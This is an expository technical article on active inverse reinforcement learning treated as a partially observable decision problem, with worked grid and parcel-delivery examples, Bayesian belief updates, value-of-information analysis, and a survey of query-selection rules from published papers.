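# Active inverse reinforcement learning as a partially observable decision problem

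## Learning a reward from behaviour, and planning when something is hidden

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from how they act. An observer watches an expert drive, cook or fly a helicopter and looks for a reward function that makes sense of the behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. IRL matters because people often cannot write the reward function down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, for which nobody has a ready formula.

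Most IRL works from a fixed log of behaviour. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent. In active IRL, by contrast, the party that does not know the reward (the learner) can influence which behaviour it sees. It might ask the person who does know (the demonstrator) to show what they would do from a particular starting point. Each choice uses resources, if only the demonstrator's time, and changes what the learner will know when it makes the next one. Active IRL is therefore a planning problem in which the reward is hidden, and the standard model for planning with hidden information is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

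In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from watching an optimal controller, and economists took up similar questions about utility in the 1970s. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, named the problem inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Two years later Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single best-guess reward with a probability distribution over rewards, and in 2009 Manuel Lopes and colleagues introduced active IRL. A survey by Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, includes a short subsection on the POMDP version.

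### A walk on nine cells

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that always knows what situation it is in. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

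A person walks on a three-by-three grid. The nine cells are the states, and the actions are steps north, south, east and west. Every step succeeds, except that a step into the outer wall leaves the person in place. The step that enters the north-west corner earns a reward of 10 and ends the walk. All other steps earn nothing. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to each state. To find the best policy, one computes $Q^*(s,a)$, the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards:

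$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

From the middle of the south row, the north-west corner is three steps away. A step north or west is on a shortest route and the reward of 10 arrives two steps later, so each has the value $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. A step south hits the wall and wastes a turn, so its value is 7.29. A step east makes the route five steps long, so its value is 6.56.

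### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Now suppose the observer knows the grid but not which corner the person is heading for, and sees the person step north from the middle of the south row. That step is optimal whether the prize is in the north-west or the north-east corner.

More data would settle that case, but a deeper ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the entire policy. A constant reward function makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Less trivial rewards can be ambiguous too. In a small MDP drawn by Ramachandran and Amir, the expert's action in one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each, and a high reward at any one of the three would explain the expert's policy. Ng and Russell called this ambiguity degeneracy and handled it by picking the reward that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives.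 This heuristic breaks the tie but discards the fact that several rewards fit. A learner that can gather more evidence needs that fact, which is why active IRL mostly builds on Bayesian IRL.

### A demonstrator who is usually right

The Bayesian version needs a probability for each action under each candidate reward. Write $\theta$ for the reward parameter, the hidden quantity that fixes which reward function is the true one. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that better actions are likelier but not certain:

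$$\pi(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*_\theta(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*_\theta(s,a')\right)}$$

With $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows the choices approach perfection. On the grid, let $\theta$ be either "north-west" or "north-east", and let $\beta$ be 1. From the middle of the south row the formula gives these probabilities for the first step:

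| Step | If the prize is north-west | If the prize is north-east |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.376 | 0.376 |
| West | 0.376 | 0.081 |
| South | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| East | 0.081 | 0.376 |

Suppose the learner starts out undecided, with probability 0.5 on each corner, and the person steps west. Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{north-west} \mid \text{west}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.376}{0.5 \times 0.376 + 0.5 \times 0.081} \approx 0.82$$

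If the person had stepped north, or walked south into the wall, the learner's belief would still be at 0.5. The strength of the evidence also depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 5$ the same step west would raise the belief above 0.999, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it would raise it to only 0.54. The formula uses only the product of $\beta$ and the rewards, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, and behaviour alone cannot fully separate $\beta$ from the size of the rewards. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) takes $\beta$ as known and notes that this is usual in related work.

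The exponential form can be derived from assumptions about how people choose, so convenience is not the only reason to use it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) derives a softmax rule of this type in two ways. Economists suppose that the person always picks the best option, but that each option's value includes a private random shock, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, that the observer cannot see. Machine-learning researchers suppose that the person gets a small bonus for keeping their choices random. When the scales of the shock and the bonus match, both assumptions give identical choice probabilities, so no record of states and actions could distinguish them. In both derivations, the person's values account for the randomness of their later choices, whereas the $Q^*$ above assumes optimal choices after the first step.

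An observer learns more from noisy choices than from perfect ones, because their frequencies show how much better one action is than another, but they still do not determine the reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch count the unknowns for a demonstrator like Kang's. Nine cells with four actions each need 36 reward numbers. The policy supplies three independent probabilities per cell, 27 in all, so nine numbers remain free, one for each cell. Suppose the walker pays a fee on entering a cell and gets it back on leaving, with interest for the delay. Its choices stay the same. Because the reward in this set-up depends on the cell and the action, the fees cancel only while each action leads where it did before. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, identifies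 the reward up to a constant. An active learner may be able to arrange the second environment, which a passive observer would see only by chance.

### Acting without knowing the state

A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state. It adds a set of possible observations and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Since the agent no longer knows where it is, it keeps a belief $b$, a probability for every state, and revises it after each action and observation:

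$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o) \sum_s T(s,a,s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. The factor $O$ weights this probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row, the third of which is a goal. The agent recognises the goal when it stands on it, but the other three cells look alike. It begins with probability one third on each of those three and tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If it does not see the goal after moving, its belief for cells 1, 2 and 4 becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, since an agent that started in cell 2 would probably have reached the goal. After another attempt to move east without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16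 and 0.74. The agent has learned that it is probably in the easternmost cell by moving, without any special sensing action.

The framework treats actions that change the world and actions that gather information in the same way. A robot loses time when it stops to ask for directions, and it learns about the route even when it drives into a dead end. Finding a plan that maximises expected reward means considering both effects of every action together.

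### Putting the reward inside the hidden state

The POMDP for active IRL treats the unknown reward parameter as another hidden variable. Suppose the learner is a delivery robot on the same grid. It has to leave a parcel in the corner the person prefers, and before doing so it may ask the person to show the first step they would take from some cell. The components are as follows.

- The state is the pair $(s, \theta)$: the robot's cell, which it can see, and the preferred corner, which it cannot. Nine cells and two corners make 18 states. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get the same product, $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$, for a two-player version in which the demonstrator may choose to teach.
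- Transitions move the robot in the ordinary way and leave $\theta$ alone. The person's preference is what it is throughout.
- The actions include task moves (four steps, and putting the parcel down) and requests, one for each of the seven cells that are not candidate corners.
- The observation after a request is what the demonstrator does.
- The observation probabilities come from the demonstrator model. If the robot asks about cell $x$, the chance of seeing step $a_H$ is $\pi(a_H \mid x, \theta)$, the Boltzmann formula again.
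- The reward charges a cost for each request and pays for the parcel according to the true $\theta$. The task ends when the parcel is down, so the payment comes too late to teach the robot anything.
- The initial belief is the prior over $\theta$.

Because $\theta$ never changes, the sum in the general update does nothing to it, and what remains after each demonstration is

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{\pi(a_H \mid x, \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi(a_H \mid x, \theta')\, b(\theta')}$$

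which is the calculation that produced 0.82. Bayesian IRL is the belief update of this POMDP; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise describe many IRL algorithms as state estimation with $\theta$ in the state. What the POMDP adds is the choice of $x$, and the choice of when to stop asking and deliver.

The designer must supply a prior and a demonstrator model, and all of the learner's conclusions depend on them. *AssistanceZero* (2025), on an assistant for people building in Minecraft, also uses a prior and a demonstrator model, the latter being a human policy that assigns probabilities to actions given the state and $\theta$. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that how far the belief moves therefore depends on the person's entire policy as well as on the action observed. A step west is evidence for the north-west corner only because a person who preferred the other corner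 would seldom have taken it.

The belief is also all that the robot needs to remember. Suppose it has seen a step west from the middle of the south row, which favours north-west by 4.7 to 1, and a step west from the middle of the north row, which favours it by 6.7 to 1. Multiplying these gives odds of about 31 to 1, a belief of 0.97, whichever demonstration came first. The history affects the belief only through that product, because the grid's transitions do not depend on $\theta$ and the robot picked its requests without knowing $\theta$. Future demonstrations depend on $\theta$ and on the cell the robot asks about, so once the robot has the belief, the old record does not help predict them. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The argument fails if the demonstrator gets tired or changes strategy. Ramachandran and Amir rule this out by assuming that the expert follows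 one fixed policy and is not exploring. Without that assumption, the hidden state must include the demonstrator's tiredness or strategy as well as $\theta$.

Planning can therefore run over pairs of a visible state and a belief. The best achievable value satisfies

$$V(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_\theta b(\theta) R(s,a;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{s',o} \Pr(s',o \mid s,a,b)\, V(s', b_{a,o}) \Big]$$

where $b_{a,o}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. For a request, the first term is just its cost. Any benefit has to come through the second term, from better decisions under a sharper belief. The equation contains no bonus for curiosity, and the learner asks exactly as much as asking is worth. That is the attraction Osa and colleagues see in the model, whose solution covers information gathering and task goals together. They also name its main drawback, the amount of computation it takes.

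### Measuring what a demonstration teaches

Since solving that equation is usually too expensive, many methods score each possible request by how much it should reduce uncertainty. The entropy of a belief, $H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta) \log_2 b(\theta)$, is one bit for an even split between two rewards and zero for certainty. The information gain of a request is the expected fall in entropy:

$$IG(x) = H(b) - \sum_{a_H} \Pr(a_H \mid x, b)\, H(b_{x,a_H})$$

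This information gain equals the mutual information between the demonstration and $\theta$. For the undecided robot, asking for one step from the middle of the south row has an expected gain of only 0.15 bits, because more than half the time the person will step north or south, from which the robot learns nothing. Asking from the middle of the north row, where the corners lie one step to either side, has an expected gain of 0.30 bits, twice as much.

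Bajgar and colleagues distinguish learning the reward from acting well on it. They note that gaining information about the reward may not help the learner act better, because once it knows which action is better in some state, finding out how much better may not change anything it does.

### What the learner can vary

The simplest thing the learner can control is the starting state. In Bajgar and colleagues' work, the learner picks where the demonstration begins and the expert carries on from there. The learner may also be able to change the environment, for instance by blocking a path or altering where actions lead. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses in each round which of a finite set of transition functions the expert will face. The aim is to find a reward that remains valid across all of them. Changing the environment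 addresses the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues describe, which no number of demonstrations in a single environment can remove.

A learner can also show the person two trajectories and ask which is better. Bajgar and colleagues observe that such an answer generally gives less information than a full demonstration, but is useful where people find it hard to demonstrate well. Modelling these questions changes only the POMDP's observation function, which now gives the probability of each answer given $\theta$ instead of the probability of each step.

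When learner and demonstrator share a task, the learner can also use its own actions to learn about the reward. If a robot carries a box halfway to one shelf and waits, it does some of the work, and the person's next move shows whether that was the right shelf.

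## A two-reward problem solved exactly

The Bellman equation over beliefs is easiest to follow on a problem small enough to solve by hand. A learner has to deliver a parcel to A or B, and θ determines which one the demonstrator wants. The right delivery gives a reward of 10, the wrong one gives −10, and either ends the task. The learner's initial belief assigns probability 0.5 to each destination. Before delivering, it may request any number of demonstrations, one at a time, each with a reward of −1. Rewards are not discounted.

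The learner can request a demonstration at a fork or in a corridor. At the fork, one branch leads to A and the other to B. The difference in value between the better branch and the other, multiplied by β, is ln 4, so the Boltzmann formula gives the demonstrator a probability of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 of taking the better branch. In the corridor, both rewards prescribe the same move, so the demonstrator's behavior does not depend on θ.

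Write $p$ for the learner's belief that the right destination is A. The Bellman equation compares four options:

$$V(p) = \max\Big\{\,20p - 10,\;\; 10 - 20p,\;\; -1 + V(p),\;\; -1 + \Pr(\text{A-branch})\,V(p_A) + \Pr(\text{B-branch})\,V(p_B)\Big\}$$

The options are, in order, delivering to A, delivering to B, requesting a corridor demonstration and requesting a fork demonstration. The probability of seeing the A-branch is $0.8p + 0.2(1-p)$, and Bayes' theorem gives the beliefs $p_A$ and $p_B$ after each branch. The corridor option subtracts 1 from the return and leaves the belief unchanged, so it can never be the maximum.

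### The solution

Each A-branch multiplies the odds on A by 4, and each B-branch divides them by 4. The belief therefore depends only on the lead, which is the number of times one branch has come up minus the number of times the other has. A lead of one gives a belief of 0.80 in the favoured destination, and a lead of two gives 16/17, or about 0.94.

Suppose the learner keeps asking for forks until one branch leads by two. Let $V_0$ be the value with the branches level and $V_1$ the value at a lead of one. From a level start, any answer produces a lead of one, so $V_0 = -1 + V_1$. At a lead of one, the next answer agrees with the leader with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Agreement brings the lead to two, where delivering is worth 8.82, and disagreement brings the learner back to level:

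$$V_1 = -1 + 0.68 \times 8.82 + 0.32\,V_0$$

The two equations give $V_0 \approx 5.88$ and $V_1 \approx 6.88$. Stopping at a lead of two is optimal, since one more request there would be worth −1 + 0.765 × 9.69 + 0.235 × 6.88 = 8.03, which is less than the 8.82 from stopping. At a lead of three, even complete certainty would add only 0.31, less than the 1 that a request subtracts.

| Lead | Belief in the favoured destination | Information gain of another fork (bits) | Deliver now | Ask once more, then deliver | Best plan |
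|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 5.88 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 6.88 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 8.82 | 7.82 | 8.82 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 9.69 | 8.69 | 9.69 |

A learner that knew θ would collect 10. A learner that doesn't know θ earns 4.12 less on average, and this difference is its regret. Requests account for 2.94 of the regret, because the learner makes 2.94 requests on average and each one reduces its reward by 1. The other 1.18 comes from deliveries to the wrong place, which are one in 17.

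Statisticians have long studied problems like this one as sequential tests between two hypotheses. *On optimal quantization rules for some problems in sequential decentralized detection* describes the Bayesian version, which imposes a penalty for each sample and for a wrong decision. Dynamic programming solves that version in the same way.

### Why one step of foresight is too little

Greedy selection values a request as if the learner had to make its final decision straight afterwards. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use this rule to decide when a language model should put a question to its user. With $U(b)$ for the value of the best final decision at belief $b$, the value of information of a question $q$ is

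$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y \Pr(y \mid q, b)\,U(b_y) - U(b)$$

where $y$ runs over the possible answers and $b_y$ is the belief after each. The model asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and stops when no question is worth its cost.

In the parcel problem, the greedy learner makes one request, because seeing a single fork raises the value of delivering from 0 to 6. It then stops at a belief of 0.8, for a total of 5.00. If it asked again and saw the same branch, it would still deliver to the destination it already favoured. If it saw the other branch, its belief would return to 0.5, where both destinations are equally good. Neither answer can improve the delivery, so the immediate value of information is exactly zero, even though a second request would provide 0.18 bits of information about θ.

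Plotted against $p$, the payoff from delivering to A is a rising straight line and the payoff from delivering to B is a falling one, so the better of the two forms a V with its point at 0.5. A demonstration spreads the belief out without changing its average, which raises the expected payoff only if the possible new beliefs lie on both sides of a bend. This happens from 0.5, where the belief moves to 0.8 or 0.2, but not from 0.8, where it moves to 0.94 or 0.5, both on the same arm of the V. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the general result: over a finite horizon, a POMDP's value function is convex and made of flat pieces, each belonging to one action. Planning further ahead adds pieces and therefore bends. Once the learner takes into account that it may ask again, the belief 0.5 is worth 5.88 instead of 0, so a contradictory answer at 0.8 returns it to a belief that still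 has value.

Information gain has the opposite problem. It correctly ranks a fork above a corridor, but every fork has positive information gain as long as the learner is uncertain, so a learner guided only by information gain would never deliver the parcel.

Tolpin and Shimony (2009), in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, encountered the greedy failure while tuning the settings of imaging machines. Their greedy scheme almost never measured a highly uncertain option, even when that option was likely to prove the best after enough measurements. They reduced the problem to two items, one of known value and one uncertain, with a very noisy measurement. The greedy scheme picks the known item and stops because a single measurement has negative net value, even though several in a row have positive net value. The gain from each extra measurement rises up to the third and then declines.

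Such curves are common. Frazier and Powell (2010) point out in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* that the marginal value of information also need not fall steadily when one must choose the best of several alternatives on a fixed measurement budget. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) states that an S-shaped curve is almost guaranteed when an experiment can only succeed or fail, because one such result reveals about as much as a single at-bat reveals about a baseball player. A fork demonstration is this kind of observation. The same work suggests a simple check, which is to compute the value of one measurement and then of two together. If the value per measurement rises, that is a reason to distrust the one-step figure.

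Tolpin and Shimony's remedy is to compute the value of making 1, 2, 3 or more measurements of the same item, take the highest value, make one measurement and then recalculate. They call it "blinkered" because it looks several measurements ahead, but only for one item at a time. In simulations with two items and up to five measurements, it lowered average regret in 15 of 16 combinations of cost and noise, by as much as 0.30 where the largest possible difference was 0.5. With four items, it did slightly worse than the greedy scheme in two combinations.

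The blinkered rule would still stop too early in the parcel problem, though narrowly. At a belief of 0.8, a batch of two more forks raises the expected payoff of the delivery from 6 to 7.92, but the requests subtract 2, which leaves 5.92. A better plan is to ask for one more fork, and for another only if the answer disagrees with the first. This conditional plan leads to the same 7.92 but needs only 1.32 requests on average, so it is worth 6.60. It uses fewer requests because the learner can stop after a confirming answer, which is impossible with a batch.

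*Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) studies how far ahead a learner has to look. The method searches all plans of up to $k$ questions, asks the best first question, and searches again after the answer. A two-question search is enough for the parcel, since it makes the optimal choice at each lead. Other problems need a longer search. If the learner needs to know the parity of three noisy bits, any one or two of them reveal nothing about it, so a two-question search finds no question worth asking, but a three-question search does. Sengupta also proves the general result that when every set of fewer than $k$ answers leaves the belief about the final answer unchanged, a search of fewer than $k$ questions finds no question worth asking.

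With $n$ questions of $m$ possible answers each, the work of searching $k$ questions ahead grows roughly as $(nm)^k$. Sengupta's method reduces this work by using information gain to pick the question and expected payoff to decide whether to ask it. The learner always considers the question that is most informative about the hidden cause, and computes the exact expected value of continuing along that sequence with the option to stop at any point. For the parcel, this gives the optimal policy if enough requests are allowed, because the fork is the only informative request. In simulations where one question reveals where the useful answers are, a variant that also evaluates every possible first question came within 0.003 of a three-question search with about a twelfth of the work, and the difference could not be distinguished from zero.

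The shortcut's performance depends on what the designer includes in the hidden state. In one of Sengupta's proofs, two yes-or-no facts jointly determine the right decision, and the learner can ask two questions. It can ask about either fact or about an irrelevant matter with four possible answers. If the hidden state contains only the two facts, the shortcut earns as much as an optimal planner. If it also contains the irrelevant matter, the shortcut earns nothing, because it uses one of its questions on that matter. Exact planning gives the same result in both cases. Reward parameters are prone to this problem because a full description of someone's preferences includes much that is irrelevant to the task.

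### Fixing the length of the learning phase

A designer might avoid planning altogether and settle in advance how many demonstrations to collect. For the parcel, the best such number is one.

| Policy | Average number of requests | Chance of a right delivery | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at once | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Always one request (also the greedy result) | 1 | 0.80 | 5.00 |
| Always three requests | 3 | 0.896 | 4.92 |
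| Up to three, stopping if the first two agree | 2.32 | 0.896 | 5.60 |
| Until one branch leads by two | 2.94 | 0.941 | 5.88 |
| Until one branch leads by three | 4.85 | 0.985 | 4.85 |

A learner limited to three requests makes the same deliveries with or without early stopping, because the third demonstration cannot change the majority when the first two agree. Skipping it in those cases saves 0.68 requests on average. Adaptive stopping still needs the right threshold. In the last row, a learner that waits for a lead of three is right more often than one that asks once, but it earns less.

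In *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) measured how much regret a fixed learning phase adds in a longer-running problem. A company shows each visitor one of two website layouts and wants as much profit as possible over $T$ visitors. The profit per visitor is noisy, and the layouts' averages differ by $\Delta$. For large $T$, the regret of every sensible strategy grows like $C \log T/\Delta$, where $C$ depends on the strategy. When the company knows $\Delta$ but not which layout is better, a test of predetermined length followed by a permanent choice has $C = 4$. Letting the data decide when the test ends reduces $C$ to 1. A strategy that mixes testing and earning throughout, and so can switch layouts at any time, has $C = 1/2$. Garivier and colleagues also prove that these are the lowest possible constants for the three kinds of strategy. When $\Delta$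 is unknown, the best strategies that test and then commit have $C = 4$, and the best that mix throughout have $C = 2$.

These constants apply in the limit of very large $T$, and the test phase must show the two layouts equally often. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) points out that the second condition matters. If a company could choose freely during its test phase, it could run the best mixed strategy and never end the test, and the gap would vanish.

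The parcel problem shows only the saving from adaptive stopping, because its requests bring no reward and its delivery gives no information. Some actions on the website give both reward and information, and an optimal learner will sometimes choose one that looks slightly worse because of what it may reveal. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, solve a problem with two coins, one of which is the better bet. The first coin wins 70 percent of the time if it is the better one and 30 percent if not; for the second, the figures are 55 and 45. An optimal player picks the first coin even when it thinks the second is slightly more likely to win, and does so over a wider range of beliefs when later winnings count for more.

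### Learning first or learning while acting

A robot in someone's kitchen, like the website and unlike the parcel, can be useful before it knows everything. Rohin Shah and colleagues built an argument on this in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which compares two designs and which Shah explained on the TalkRL podcast in 2022. In reward learning, one module works out what the person wants and passes its conclusion, possibly a whole distribution over rewards, to a second module that acts on it. In assistance, a single planner does both and learns about θ only in order to act well.

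The second design sounds as if it needs a theory of two players. It does not, provided the person follows a fixed policy $\pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)$. As *AssistanceZero* reports, Shah and colleagues showed that finding the robot's best response to such a person is the same as solving a POMDP with one agent. The person becomes part of the environment, with θ hidden as before. When the robot takes action $a_R$, the probability of the next state is

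$$\Pr(s' \mid s, \theta, a_R) = \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)$$

The sum averages over the person's possible actions, as it would over any other random part of the environment. The robot updates its belief about θ from both the person's action and the new state. This formulation still works if the person reacts to what the robot has done so far, provided the state includes the relevant history and the rule behind the reactions stays the same. But if the person chooses a policy in light of the robot's policy, the transition probabilities depend on the solution, and the problem is a game again.

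In Shah's main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess would probably be wrong. But all three pies have the same crust, so the robot can make the crust, wait for Alice, ask her which filling she wants and then finish the pie. This plan depends on an answer the robot expects to get later. A robot with a separate learning phase has nothing useful to do until Alice comes home, because it must finish estimating the reward before it starts acting and cannot ask questions after that.

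The separation also affects which questions seem worth asking. Shah imagines a household robot that asks when its owner likes to have dinner, then what colour they would paint the house, and then where they would want to hide if Martians landed. Each answer gives information about θ. Only the acting module can predict that the Martian landing will not come up, and the learning module does not use that prediction. The same problem arises with the parcel if a correct delivery gives a reward of 1 and a wrong one gives −1, while a request still gives −1. Asking is then pointless, because even certainty about θ would add no more reward than a single request takes away. But the first fork still carries 0.28 bits about θ, so a learning module that uses only its belief will request it.

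A robot that plans for assistance can also learn from what a person is doing while helping them do it. For example, when it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl. Under reward learning, it would watch the whole pie being made and help only the next time. Shah counts ordinary IRL as reward learning because the demonstration is one episode and the robot's own attempt is another.

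Shah explains that reward learning is equivalent to assistance with two restrictions: the interaction has two phases, and the first is only for communication. The integrated robot can therefore follow any plan the divided robot can, so with the same prior, the same model of the person and perfect planning, it cannot do worse. How much better it does depends on the task. In the parcel problem, it does no better than a divided robot whose stopping rule for learning takes the payoffs into account, since all the asking comes before the delivery. Alternating between the modules, say ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, does not in general remove the divided robot's disadvantage, because neither module's planning accounts for the other.

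The argument concerns optimal agents. Shah says the paper is about whether optimal behaviour is what people want, not how to compute it, which is intractable in general. But approximate solutions can still provide some of the benefit. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) compares an approximate POMDP assistant with systems that first predict the user's goal and then help with it. Such systems may not predict the goal confidently until the user has almost reached it, which leaves them little to do. The POMDP assistant helps while several goals are still possible, and users reached their goals faster and with less input when they used it.

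## Choosing the state from which an expert demonstrates

In the simplest form of active IRL, the learner picks a starting state, the expert demonstrates from there, and the environment resets. The learner receives no reward or penalty during this process. After the last demonstration, it commits to a policy, called the apprentice policy. Bajgar and colleagues study this set-up with a fixed number of demonstrations and a learner that is given the whole MDP except the reward.

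The reset simplifies the POMDP. The learner has no position of its own, so the belief over θ is all it needs to track. With $n$ demonstrations left, the best achievable value is

$$V_n(b) = \max_x \sum_\tau \Pr(\tau \mid x, b)\, V_{n-1}(b_{x,\tau}), \qquad V_0(b) = U(b)$$

where $x$ is the starting state, $\tau$ is the demonstration and $U(b)$ is the worth of ending with belief $b$. For someone who wants to know the reward itself, perhaps to study what motivates mice in a maze, $U(b)$ is minus the entropy of the belief. For someone who wants an apprentice that behaves well, $U(b)$ is the expected value of the best apprentice policy. That policy is easy to find for any single belief. As Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, point out, it is the policy that is optimal for the average of the candidate rewards.

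The difficulty is that the number of possible beliefs grows quickly with each query. On an eight-by-eight grid, a one-step demonstration can start in any of 64 states and show any of five actions. One query can therefore lead to 320 results, and two queries to 102,400. Published methods avoid this growth by scoring each starting state and asking for a demonstration from the highest-scoring one.

### Scoring rules from 2009 to 2023

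Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that uncertainty about the reward is a poor guide to where to ask. If a state has only one available action, every candidate reward predicts the same behaviour there, and a demonstration teaches nothing. Their rule looks at uncertainty about the expert's policy instead. The learner draws a sample of rewards from its belief and works out, for each one, the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $x$. It sorts these probabilities into $K$ equal bins between 0 and 1. With $\mu_{xa}(k)$ for the share of the sample in bin $k$, the score is

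$$\bar H(x) = -\frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a,k} \mu_{xa}(k) \log \mu_{xa}(k)$$

This score is high where the sampled rewards imply different probabilities for the expert's actions, even if they all imply the same best action. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first, one action is worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 1. In the second, each action is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise. The apprentice already knows the best action in the first state, but the values 5 and 7 imply slightly different Boltzmann policies, so the entropy there is 1 bit, compared with 0.86 bits in the second state, where the best action is unknown.

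How much this counts against the original rule depends on $\beta$ and the binning. The calculation uses $\beta = 2$, at which the expert takes the better action more than 99.9 percent of the time whether it is worth 5 or 7. With ten bins, both probabilities fall in the same bin and the problem disappears. At $\beta = 0.2$ the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.77, which fall in different bins, and the binned rule picks the wrong state, which scores 1 bit against 0.44 for the other. Cohn and colleagues avoid this error by binning each reward's optimal policy rather than its noisy one. Their own objection is that the score does not account for how likely the agent is to reach a state or how much reward it would lose by acting wrongly there.

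Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the problem into a search through a finite list of candidate rewards. Let $h_\theta(x,a)$ be +1 if action $a$ is optimal in state $x$ under candidate θ, and −1 if it is not. The learner asks at the state with the smallest value of

$$W(x) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, h_\theta(x,a)$$

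If each candidate has a single optimal action in every state, $W(x)$ equals $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of the action most likely to be optimal. The learner therefore requests a demonstration from the state where $p$ is lowest, much as a binary search uses the query that splits the remaining possibilities most evenly.

This rule is attractive because, with $M$ candidates, the chance of settling on a wrong one after $t$ queries is at most $M(1-\lambda)^t$, so the number of queries needed grows only with the logarithm of $M$. The constant $\lambda$ depends on how noisy the expert is and how well the available queries separate the candidates. The proof assumes a single optimal action per state and a learner that overestimates the expert's error rate. If the learner uses the exact rate, $\lambda$ is zero and the bound is vacuous. The proof also assumes that a chain of states links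 any two states, and that at most one candidate's optimal action changes at each link.

Melo and Lopes explain that this last condition fails if the list covers every possible policy. Then the expert's action in one state gives no information about any other state, so the learner has to ask about all of them and choosing queries carefully can hardly help. The savings from active IRL therefore depend on a prior that links behaviour in different states. With such a prior, the savings can be large. With 500 candidate rewards, the rule found the right one after about 10 queries in a driving simulation with 16,875 states. A maze with only 900 states took about 20 queries, probably because its reward was zero everywhere except at the goal, so many candidates led to the same actions over large areas.

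Since $h_\theta$ records only whether an action is optimal, this rule also treats a fatal mistake and a trivial one alike. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score states by how much the apprentice could lose. They take the policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the most probable reward, and for each sampled reward compute

$$Z_\theta(s) = V^*_\theta(s) - V^{\pi}_\theta(s)$$

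which is the value lost by following $\pi$ from state $s$ if θ is the true reward. The score is a high percentile of these losses, usually the 95th, which people in finance call the value at risk. This also gives a rule for stopping: the learner is done when the score is below a chosen threshold in every state. The threshold can be a percentage of the optimal value, which makes it easier to choose.

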